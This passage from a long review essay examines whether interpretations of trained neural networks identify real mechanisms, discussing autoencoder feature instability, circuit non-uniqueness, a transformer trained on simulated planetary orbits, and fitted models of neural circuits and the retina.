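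Even with the size fixed, the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and matched up their features as closely as possible. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

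Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of features matched between autoencoders of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute such high figures to the use of smaller autoencoders of an older design. They also used a stricter test for a match. Instability therefore isn't inevitable, but they found that it was worse for the newer design and grew with the number of features.

Features that appeared in more of the nine autoencoders were easier to describe on average, but some that appeared in only one also had accurate, specific descriptions. A clear description therefore does not guarantee that another training run would find the same feature. In theory, sparsity can be enough to determine the features, but Paulo and Belrose point out that autoencoder training has many local optima, and different seeds lead to different ones.

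### What agreement between runs can show

The scientific model can also come out differently each time it is trained. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this *underspecification*, meaning that the data and training procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate models will result. They retrained models, changing only the random seed. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed on unusual data, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training set.

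In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six ways for a network to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each method, and all 600 were more than 96% accurate, so accuracy was not enough to tell which method a network used.

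One precaution is to train the model and the autoencoder several times and keep only the features that recur. A feature that appears in nine runs out of nine is very unlikely to be an accident of one starting point. But the runs must be independent. Paulo and Belrose describe a study that found good matches between autoencoders for neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind told them that all the autoencoders in that collection had started from the same random seed, which probably explains much of the agreement.

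Independent training runs can still share a mistake if they share data. Suppose one hospital treats most of the severe cases of a disease and leaves its blood samples at room temperature for an extra hour, which activates stress genes. Twenty models trained on the pooled samples with different seeds may all predict severity from those genes and contain a clear "stress response" feature. Their agreement rules out chance in training as the explanation, but the stress response has nothing to do with the disease. Training another model on the same samples would not expose the mistake, but training one on promptly frozen samples from another hospital might. The same limit applies when neuroscientists use consistency to choose between models of neural activity.

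### Validation and identification

In another experiment, Yavuz showed that an interpretation can pass all the usual checks and still mislead. He found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons had a similar effect on new questions. These results suggested that the neurons held the model's knowledge of each capital, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have encoded which capital was correct.

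Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of gap is widespread, and sum up their case as "validation is not identification." Validation shows what happened when researchers intervened on a model, while identification requires a reason why that result supports the proposed mechanism and not a rival. For example, when copying activations changes a model's output, researchers usually conclude that the model normally uses the pathway being tested. This assumes that the copying didn't switch on a different, normally dormant pathway.

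Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, and eight wholly or partly treated a validation score as if it established identification. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were mainly about how validation can fail. Two people then independently coded 30 papers. None of the 30 had a dedicated section, and 19 to 26 relied on a validation score, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

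These numbers are weak evidence. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The coders of the 30 saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would have missed any assumptions section in the main text. They also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu acknowledge all this and say that their position does not depend on how common the problem is. That seems right, since the searches by Méloux and colleagues show that many explanations can all get perfect validation scores.

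Their remedy comes from econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim. They want interpretability papers to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. This may be premature or produce boilerplate, but a researcher who draws conclusions about a cell from a network relies on these assumptions whether or not the paper lists them.

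### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues raise the most direct reply to their own results: uniqueness may not matter. On this pragmatic view, a good explanation is one that lets people predict and control what a model does. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Likewise, an engineer who wants to stop a model from giving a harmful answer needs only one circuit that works.

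The reply is less convincing when the aim is to learn about the world. Suppose a model predicts that a gene will be active, and two circuits account for that output equally well, one through factor A and the other through factor D. The circuits suggest silencing different genes in the cell. If the researcher silences A and the gene switches off, that result is evidence about the cell whether or not the circuit was unique. Non-uniqueness then leads only to some wasted experiments on the wrong candidates. It is a much more serious problem when the researcher treats the circuit itself as the evidence.

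A second reply is that rival explanations may differ only in detail. Many of the 159 mappings in the XOR network use the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out, which would not matter to someone interested in the world. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in language models. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, where the right continuation is D, and used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from runs on common, rare and in-between words.

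The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections found in most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ because the method has to select among connections that are individually dispensable. The same tests did detect the difference in small networks they had trained to follow two different rules.

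Not every set of rival circuits can be reconciled like this. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Agreement at a coarse level can also be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent from one example to the next, but largely because the same components appeared in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

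Sun and Toneva offer a third reply, which is to measure whether two interpretations are equivalent. They count them as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make a variant of the first by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether the variant's activations are closer to the original's or to the second network's, allowing for linear transformations. If both networks work the same way, each should be closer about half the time. They repeat this with variants of both networks and convert the results into a score called *congruity*, which is 1 when variants are closer to each network equally often and 0 when every variant is closer to its own original.

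The score worked well on the 600 networks with known methods. It was high for networks that used the same method, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. So researchers can sometimes learn that two networks work alike without first describing how either works. However, Sun and Toneva used published circuits to decide which parts of GPT-2 and Pythia were safe to alter when making the variants. If other circuits would explain those models equally well, the score may depend on which circuit the researcher starts from.

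## Simulated planetary orbits, where the law is known

Simulated planetary orbits follow Newton's law of gravity, so researchers can train a network on them and then check whether it has learned the law. In most sciences, when two readings of a network disagree, researchers have to compare them with the world without knowing the right answer in advance.

Astronomy also has two rival accounts of planetary orbits. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Both predict the same orbit when no other body disturbs the planet.

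### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 billion tokens of data from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each token stood for a coordinate. The researchers divided each axis, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins, and the network learned to predict which bins a planet would occupy next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed put.

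To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues designed an *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion follows from its current state, which consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star. The researchers created 100 tasks, each using a random linear formula to calculate a number from the state at one point in each of 100 orbits. For each task, they *fine-tuned* (further trained) a separate copy of the network to predict that number, then had it make predictions for other orbits.

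For any two inputs x and x′, the researchers measured how similarly the copies treated them:

similarity(x, x′) = −(average over all tasks D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²)

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on task D. If the network relies on the state, inputs with similar states should get similar predictions in every task, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The transformer matched the oracle poorly. Its fine-tuned copies often made nearly the same prediction for orbits with very different states, and clearly different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

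The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the gravitational force on a planet. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. The same procedure found the right law every time when applied to the oracle's predictions.

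Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their appendix suggests a simpler explanation. The five samples were random draws from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so all five formulas were fitted to outputs of the same function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search may return a different poor fit for each sample. The result is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network contains several laws.

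### Which masses an orbit reveals

A planet of mass m at distance r from a star of mass M feels a force GmM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Force equals mass times acceleration, so

m × acceleration = GmM/r², and therefore acceleration = GM/r²

A planet's own mass, m, cancels out of the equation for its acceleration, so a pebble that started in the Earth's position with the Earth's velocity would follow practically the same orbit. The star's mass stays in the equation, and an astronomer can calculate it from the size and period of the orbit. Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull between planets and treated the star's movement as negligible, so their sequences contained essentially no information about m.

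The force, however, is proportional to m, which ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses. Two planets could follow identical orbits while the forces on them differed by a factor of 10,000. Nobody could predict the force from such a sequence alone, even with perfect knowledge of Newton's law. This limit did not apply to the oracle, because its inputs included both masses.

Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding the true force at two points of every test orbit to the fine-tuning data. Two values are more than enough to work out the planet's mass, but they are not in the input when the network makes a prediction. The network would have to identify the orbit and retrieve a mass stored during fine-tuning. The task therefore tests memory as well as physics, and asking for acceleration instead of force would have been fairer.

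Two of their other experiments largely avoid the problem. In one, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence had size 1, which cancels out both masses. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it still predicted the rest poorly. Most of these orbits are nearly circular, and the rescaled force on the Earth varies by only about 7%, so predicting a force of constant size toward the Sun would have been nearly right.

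In the other experiment, they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses that orbit a common centre. The lighter body traces the larger orbit, so the two paths together can reveal both masses. The results were nearly identical, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong. Some of these sequences may have been too short to reveal the masses well, because two such bodies 20 AU apart take more than 600 years to complete an orbit and no sequence covered more than 500 years. Still, the two experiments together suggest that the hidden masses were not the only reason for the failure.

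A failure on this kind of test does not prove that a model lacks the law. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other 440 times were poor, although such models can state Newton's law when asked.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

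Fine-tuning changes a network, so it may erase the knowledge the researcher wants to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it with a linear probe, which left the network unchanged, and recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90. When they fine-tuned the network instead, the correlation fell to about 0.05. Fine-tuning had discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, in favour of constants such as mass. That would fit the three formulas that don't include distance.

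Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that, for a simulated supernova, fine-tuning gave high accuracy even though the original network had failed to learn the dynamics. These results make the inductive bias probe harder to interpret, although Vafa and colleagues found in the board game Othello that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on new tasks about the board. The probe measures what a network does after further training, which matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune it. It gives only indirect evidence of how the original network makes its predictions.

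### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original transformer did not learn Newton's law, and trace the failure to design choices. One was dividing the coordinates into bins and treating each bin as a separate symbol. The network starts with no information about which bins are neighbours and has to learn this in training. It learned it poorly. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network's representation of the bins with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. With coordinates this imprecise, the network can hardly calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

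Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates. But small errors then built up as the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size they tried.

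Even then, the network represented force precisely only when the researchers also limited its *context length*, the number of past positions it receives. In these simulations a single planet orbited a fixed star of constant mass, and "force" meant acceleration, so the planet's hidden mass did not matter. The researchers probed the network for the force and for measurements of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

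| | Two past positions | A hundred past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² of probes for force | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| R² of probes for the ellipse | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| Error in predicted orbits | Higher | Lower |

The last row shows that the more accurate network is the one without the precise representation of force. This should worry anyone who hopes to learn science from the most accurate model available.

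Two positions are enough for Newtonian mechanics because they give both where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving. If r is the planet's position relative to the star and Δt is a short time step, then approximately

r_next = 2r_now − r_before − (Δt)² × GM × r_now/|r_now|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star. The rule doubles any error in the current position, whereas fitting a curve to a hundred positions averages the errors out. This may be why the network with two positions predicts less well.

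This remedy would not have worked on the original data, where the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 suns and could not be calculated from two positions. Three exact positions would have been enough, but the bins were too coarse. By this rule, the Sun's gravity shifts the Earth in one week by about 0.0145 AU from where it would otherwise have been, almost exactly the width of one bin. For Jupiter the shift is about one twenty-seventh as large. With weekly positions, a network had to use a long history to detect the force at all, so the format of the data probably favoured curve-fitting.

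### A planet given a sudden push

The two ways of predicting an orbit give different answers if something disturbs the planet. Suppose the planet moves at speed 1 around a circle of radius 1, in units where GM = 1, and the time step is 0.2. When it reaches the point (1, 0), a collision raises its speed to 1.2 without changing its direction. By Newton's laws, it will then follow an ellipse whose farthest point is 2.57 from the star.

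Neither method can foresee the collision, so both are wrong about the next position. They predict (0.980, 0.199), but the planet arrives at (0.9802, 0.2384). The two-step rule then uses only this position and the one before it:

r_next = 2 × (0.9802, 0.2384) − (1, 0) − 0.04 × (0.955, 0.232) = (0.922, 0.468)

This is correct to three decimal places. The ellipse method must fit a hundred positions, 99 of which lie on the old circle. If it continues that circle at the same speed, it predicts (0.921, 0.389), which is wrong by about 0.08. The problem is worse after 38 steps, when the planet is near its farthest point but 62 of the positions still lie on the old circle, because no single ellipse around the star fits all hundred. The method recovers fully only when the old positions have dropped out of the context, after about a hundred steps.

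This calculation is about two idealised methods. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with a Newtonian mechanism would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test it on a pushed planet. A real network with a long context might learn to give recent positions more weight. A network with a context of two might also pass the test without calculating any force, because two exact positions a short time apart are enough to determine the new ellipse when the star's mass is fixed. The push is therefore a better test of whether a network uses a long or short context than of whether it fits ellipses or calculates forces.

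The ellipse reading is true, because only its star pulled on each simulated planet, which made the orbit an ellipse. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Kepler's ellipse as a gain in understanding, because he could derive the observed positions from a compact geometric model. The length of the ellipse also determines a physical quantity, the planet's energy per unit of mass. But the ellipse describes the planet's path without identifying what keeps the planet on it. It covers fewer cases than Newton's law and does not cover the push. This limit would be serious for biologists, who want mechanisms largely to predict the effects of disturbances.

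### What the probes leave open

High probe scores do not show that the network with two positions predicts orbits by calculating a force. Rearranging the two-step rule gives

GM × r_now/|r_now|³ = (2r_now − r_before − r_next)/(Δt)²

The left side is the force with its sign reversed, and the right side is a linear combination of two inputs and the correct output. A linear probe could therefore recover the horizontal and vertical components of the force from any network that predicts accurately and retains its inputs, however it reaches the prediction. The size of the force is not a linear function of the positions, so a high probe score for the size is better evidence.

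An intervention would be better still. A researcher could change the activations along the direction the probe identified, by the equivalent of one extra unit of force, and check whether the predicted position moves by (Δt)², or 0.04. Liu and colleagues used only probes, which also require the researcher to know what to look for. That is easy for gravity but may be impossible for an undiscovered mechanism.

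Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, deals with both problems in a study of a swinging pendulum. He trained DreamerV3, a network that predicts future observations, on video of the pendulum without giving it any physical measurements. He then searched its activations for a quantity that stayed constant during each swing but differed between swings, by looking for the lowest value of

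(average variance within a trajectory) / (total variance)

The search used no information about energy, but in three separately trained networks it found a quantity whose correlation with the pendulum's energy was between 0.967 and 0.975.

Bao also ran the search on six networks with random weights, and there the correlation reached 0.908. So a flexible probe can find something that looks like energy in a network that has learned nothing. Two other checks are more convincing. When he trained networks on a damped pendulum, which gradually loses energy, the search found no conserved quantity. And when the original networks predicted 50 frames ahead on their own, the quantity drifted. Pushing it back towards its starting value reduced their errors by 2.9% to 3.5%, whereas random corrections of the same kind typically increased them by about half. The improvement was small, and in one of the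 three networks several random corrections worked better. But Bao showed that the quantity affects the predictions, which he could not have shown with a probe alone.

### Networks with physics built in

Other researchers had already recovered force laws from neural networks by building some physics into them. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a *graph network*, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, one part of the network calculates a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each body, much as Newtonian mechanics adds up the forces on a body, and another part converts the total into the body's acceleration.

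Cranmer and colleagues trained these networks on simulated particles, then tested how well combinations of the true force components could reproduce the message components that varied most. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the R² was 0.004 when each message had 100 numbers and 0.993 when it had only two. It was 0.990 when they kept all 100 but penalised large values, so that the network used only a few. They argue that when a message has only as many dimensions as the force, it should be a rotated version of the force.

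Symbolic regression on the messages then recovered many of the laws. One formula for the inverse-square force included the mass of the attracting particle but not that of the attracted particle, as expected for a network trained on accelerations, since the attracted particle's mass cancels. The networks with the penalty also predicted best in most cases, so a readable mechanism does not always reduce accuracy. But the penalty failed for electrically charged particles in two dimensions, where it gave an R² of only 0.004, while limiting the messages to two numbers gave 0.947.

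In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to 30 years of real positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They built in Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and his third, that two bodies pull on each other equally in opposite directions. They also gave each body one adjustable number to serve as its mass. Symbolic regression recovered the law of gravity as a formula that predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers used the formula to estimate the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

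Errors were generally largest for bodies that have little effect on the others. Lemos and colleagues call the masses of such bodies "unidentifiable", for the same reason that a planet's mass could not be inferred from the simulated orbits. They acknowledge that they could not have recovered the law without the built-in assumptions. Because these assumptions already included that forces exist and cause acceleration, the network only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, a narrower but still substantial problem.

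Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a problem where nobody knew the right formula, predicting the density of matter around clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. When they withheld the masses, the method found a similar formula based on relative speeds, with an error of 0.120. They suggest that speed is a proxy for mass, because heavier clumps accelerate their neighbours more. If so, speed has much the same role as the bystander gene, and it took knowledge of gravity to recognise this.

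### Extracting a mechanism after training

Posner and colleagues rely partly on the orbit experiment to argue that explanatory structure "cannot simply be extracted after training" and that training has to encourage it. The physics experiments support part of this claim. Liu and colleagues changed how much of the past their network received, and Cranmer and colleagues changed the size of their network's messages. Both changes greatly affected what the researchers could read from the networks. If training produces a network that fits ellipses instead of calculating force, no interpretability method can find a force calculation in it.

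The stronger claim, that extraction after ordinary training does not work, seems wrong. Bao did nothing to make his networks conserve energy, yet he found a conserved quantity in them and showed that it mattered. Internò and colleagues recovered the inverse-square pattern from a network that they had not designed to reveal it. The R² of 0.004 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cranmer and colleagues checked only two of the 100 message components, and the force may have been spread across the others. Posner and colleagues themselves allow that scale alone might eventually give models explanatory structure.

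Encouraging a model to learn the right structure also requires some knowledge of that structure. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs no more when the star's mass is fixed. When important variables are unmeasured, older measurements can carry information about them. A biologist who limited a model to a cell's two most recent RNA measurements might remove the only evidence of an unmeasured protein, making the true mechanism harder to learn.

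## Models of neural circuits compared with simulated and measured circuits

Neuroscientists often record many neurons at once, train a network to reproduce the recordings, and then study the network instead of the brain because they can inspect every connection in the network. Researchers can test this approach on a simulated circuit by recording its activity, training a network on the recordings, and comparing the network with the circuit. They can also record cells in a real circuit and compare them with the parts of a model.

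### Equally accurate models with different dynamics

Neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys switch irregularly between vigorous and faint firing. The circuit may have two stable states, with noise moving it from one to the other, or a single stable state that its activity fluctuates around. Neuroscientists call a stable state an *attractor* because activity returns to it after a small disturbance.

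In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, Genkin and Engel (2020) tested whether a flexible model could settle questions of this kind. Their model treats the circuit's activity as a ball rolling over a hilly landscape while noise shakes it. The ball's position, x, sets how likely a neuron is to fire, and it changes according to

rate of change of x = −D × (slope of the landscape at x) + noise

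where D reflects the strength of the noise. Each valley is an attractor. The landscape can take any continuous shape, so the model covers both explanations and many others, and a researcher can see which one it has adopted by looking at the shape. This made it possible to study errors in fitting without the added difficulty of interpreting a neural network.

Genkin and Engel generated artificial spikes from landscapes they had chosen, then fitted a landscape to the spikes in many small steps. The fitted landscape closely matched the true one at some intermediate step, then developed false features as fitting continued. The usual safeguard is to keep the model that best predicts data withheld from training, but the false features hardly affected the predictions. As Engel told Nautilus, in *AI is helping scientists explain the brain*, "A model can make good predictions about data and still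 be wrong." The withheld data were also noisy, so chance played a large part in which model was selected. The selected model matched the true landscape in some simulated datasets but had false features in others.

This is a different problem from equivalence classes, which no amount of data can resolve. When Genkin and Engel drew new spikes at every step, imitating an unlimited supply of data, they recovered the true landscape. The false features came from the noise in a limited sample. True features should be the same in every sample, while noise should differ, so they proposed the following method:

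1. Split the recordings in half and fit a series of models to each half.
2. Measure each model's complexity, meaning how much structure its landscape imposes on the activity.
3. Compare models of equal complexity from the two halves.
4. Keep the most complex models that still agree.

The third step matters because the same feature can appear early in one series and late in the other. In simulations, the two landscapes overlapped closely up to about the true complexity and diverged beyond it. In the monkey recordings, the models that predicted best differed between the two halves of the data, but the new method gave a consistent landscape with two valleys, which favours two stable states.

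*When Predict Can Also Explain* describes a simulated "teacher" network of 64 units that remembers two binary values, and many "student" networks fitted to its activity. It proposes choosing among students that predict equally well by how well their internal states support new predictions learned from only a few examples.

Comparing results across samples also exposes noise in the data, which comparing training runs on the same data does not, but it can't expose an error that affects every sample in the same way. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* suggests that such errors are common when most of the neurons driving a circuit are unrecorded. It reports that non-identifiability shifted estimates of how strongly neurons influence one another, rather than only making them more variable.

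### False connections between correlated neurons

In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) showed that even sophisticated methods, given unlimited data from every neuron, tend to infer connections between neurons that are strongly correlated but not connected. This happens when a method's statistical model differs from how the neurons behave, which is inevitable to some degree in a real brain.

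Suppose neuron B excites neuron C, and neuron A has no connection to C. C saturates easily, so it fires at a rate of 1 whenever B is active at all. A and B tend to be active together, and four combinations of their activity occur equally often.

| Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |

The best linear fit is C = −0.13 + 0.40A + 0.13B. It gives the nonexistent connection from A three times the weight of the real connection from B, and more recordings of the same kind would not change this. A model that allowed for saturation would give A no weight, because C stays silent when only A is active.

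Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) says that researchers typically overestimate connectivity when variables are strongly correlated. The problem is therefore worst in circuits whose neurons strongly influence one another, which are often the ones neuroscientists most want to understand.

Das and Fiete suggest using a simple input to suppress the circuit's activity. This pushes the circuit far from its usual state, and its neurons may then be less tightly correlated. They prefer data collected this way to sophisticated algorithms applied to a circuit in equilibrium, in a passage quoted by Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits are* (2020). The experimenter doesn't have to target individual neurons, so this method may be easier than most of the interventions that the identifiability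 theorems require.

### How unrecorded neurons create a false attractor

A fitted network might still reveal the general kind of mechanism even if individual connections are hard to infer. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this for short-term memory in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* (2024). They point out that even recordings of tens of thousands of neurons cover only a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits.

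A circuit can hold a memory in at least two ways. In a *line attractor*, neurons excite one another just enough to keep activity where an input set it, so the circuit can hold any value along a line of stable states. In a *feedforward chain*, each neuron passes its activity to the next without sustaining its own, so the memory lasts while the signal travels along the chain.

Qian and colleagues simulated both kinds of circuit and fitted networks to recordings of some of the neurons. They then calculated a line attractor score from the fitted network's two longest timescales, τ₁ and τ₂:

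score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

Researchers studying aggression in mice had treated scores of around 1 as evidence of an approximate line attractor. The network fitted to a real line attractor scored 6.67, and the network fitted to a chain scored 6.13, although the chain contained no attractor. A score of 6.13 means that the network's longest timescale was about 70 times its next longest.

In the simplest case, suppose a researcher records only the last neuron in a chain. Each neuron excites the next with strength 1 and receives its own random input. Without further input, a neuron's activity falls to 37% of its starting value in a time τ.

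1. A signal from far up the chain reaches the last neuron gradually, because every neuron on the way smooths it. The last neuron's activity therefore changes slowly.
2. The fitted network contains only the recorded neuron, so it cannot attribute the slow changes to neurons further up.
3. It can produce slow changes only if the neuron excites itself. A self-connection of strength a lengthens the neuron's memory from τ to τ/(1 − a).
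4. The fitting procedure therefore chooses a positive value of a, although the true value is zero.

The formula that Qian and colleagues derive for unlimited data gives the following results for this case.

| Unrecorded neurons before the recorded one | Fitted self-connection (true value 0) | Memory of the fitted neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5τ |
| 10 | 0.73 | 3.7τ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11τ |
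| 1,000 | 0.97 | 36τ |

With a self-connection of exactly 1, the neuron would hold any value indefinitely, so the longer the chain, the more the neuron looks like an attractor. Recording a few more neurons doesn't remove the error. Qian and colleagues proved that if the researcher records several neighbours at the end of a very long chain, the fitted network has the correct connections between them but adds a false self-connection to the first recorded neuron, which receives the signal from the unrecorded part.

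If the connections are symmetric, so that each pair of neurons influence each other equally, the fitted network cannot overestimate the longest timescale. It can also detect a true line attractor from recordings of 5% of the neurons. A fitted network will therefore usually show a line attractor when the circuit has one, but it may also show one when the circuit is a chain, so finding one is only weak evidence that the circuit has a line attractor. Several other fitting methods also produced false attractors in related simulations, and the problem persisted when Qian and colleagues gave the fitted network extra units to represent the unrecorded neurons.

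An experiment could distinguish the longest chain in the table from the fitted network. If an experimenter briefly raised the activity of the recorded neuron at the end of the chain, less than 1% of the extra activity would remain after 5τ, whereas the fitted network predicts 87%.

### Retina models and recorded interneurons

In real tissue, researchers do not know the whole circuit, but they can sometimes record from parts of it that were not in the model's training data. The retina is a good place to try this. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through *interneurons*, including bipolar and amacrine cells, to ganglion cells, which send the result to the brain.

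In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) trained three-layer networks to predict the firing of 26 ganglion cells from three salamander retinas. The retinas were shown natural images that jittered to mimic small eye movements. Each of the first two layers had eight types of unit, repeated across the image. The predictions were nearly as accurate as the cells' variability allowed.

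The researchers then compared the units with 43 interneurons recorded in other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. They showed the networks and the interneurons the same flickering checkerboard. For each interneuron, they searched all 16 types of unit at every position for the one whose activity correlated most strongly with the interneuron's. These correlations were about as strong as the best ones between one recorded interneuron and another.

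The search gave the network an advantage, since each interneuron could be matched with any of 15,776 units but only 42 other interneurons. Still, the matching units also responded to similar patterns in space and time, and networks trained from different random starts gave similar results, so the matches are unlikely to be due to luck. Most of the recorded cells were OFF cells, which respond when light dims, so the study provides less evidence about ON cells, which respond when light brightens.

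A match with interneuron recordings is stronger evidence than accurate output, because it can rule out some of the internal arrangements that would produce the same ganglion-cell firing. Training included none of these recordings, so the comparison could easily have failed.

### Two readings of the same response

The networks also reproduced many responses that physiologists had found using artificial stimuli, including the *omitted stimulus response*. When a regular series of flashes stops, a ganglion cell fires a large burst around the time it would have responded to the next flash. For 6 to 12 flashes a second, the delay between the last flash and the burst grows with the interval between flashes.

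In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) used an earlier network of the same kind to explain this. They calculated how much each unit in the first layer contributed to the response:

contribution = unit's filtered input × average sensitivity of the output to that unit

The average covers every brightness of the stimulus from a blank grey screen to full strength, and the contributions add up exactly to the network's output. Because the flashes filled the screen, Tanaka and colleagues could combine the contributions from all positions of each type, reducing their number from 10,368 to eight. Three types were enough to reproduce the effect.

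One type mainly produced the small responses to regular flashes, and the other two produced the burst. One of these two peaked early and added up several recent flashes, while the other peaked late and responded only to the last flash. When the flashes were closer together, the early type contributed more, so the burst came sooner. Earlier models had either assumed rhythms that later recordings did not find or failed to reproduce this shift in the burst's peak.

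Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, also found three types but described them differently. They attributed the burst to one OFF type and one ON type, whereas Tanaka and colleagues (2019) had attributed it to two ON pathways and the response to the regular flashes to an OFF pathway. Some of the difference may be labelling, because Tanaka and colleagues classified pathways by their net effect on the ganglion cell, which can differ from how the unit itself responds to light. But an experimenter who wants to silence the cells responsible for the burst needs to know which ones they are. Both papers present their accounts as hypotheses for future experiments.

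The explanation of *latency coding*, the tendency of ganglion cells to respond sooner to stronger stimuli, changed too. Tanaka and colleagues attributed it to a slow ON pathway whose delayed inhibition cuts short the response of a fast OFF pathway, and considered this consistent with all the known experiments. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found latency coding within each pathway separately. Both explanations fit the normal response, but drug experiments done years earlier could distinguish between them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues noticed that in those experiments the OFF pathway had still shown latency coding when the ON pathway was blocked.

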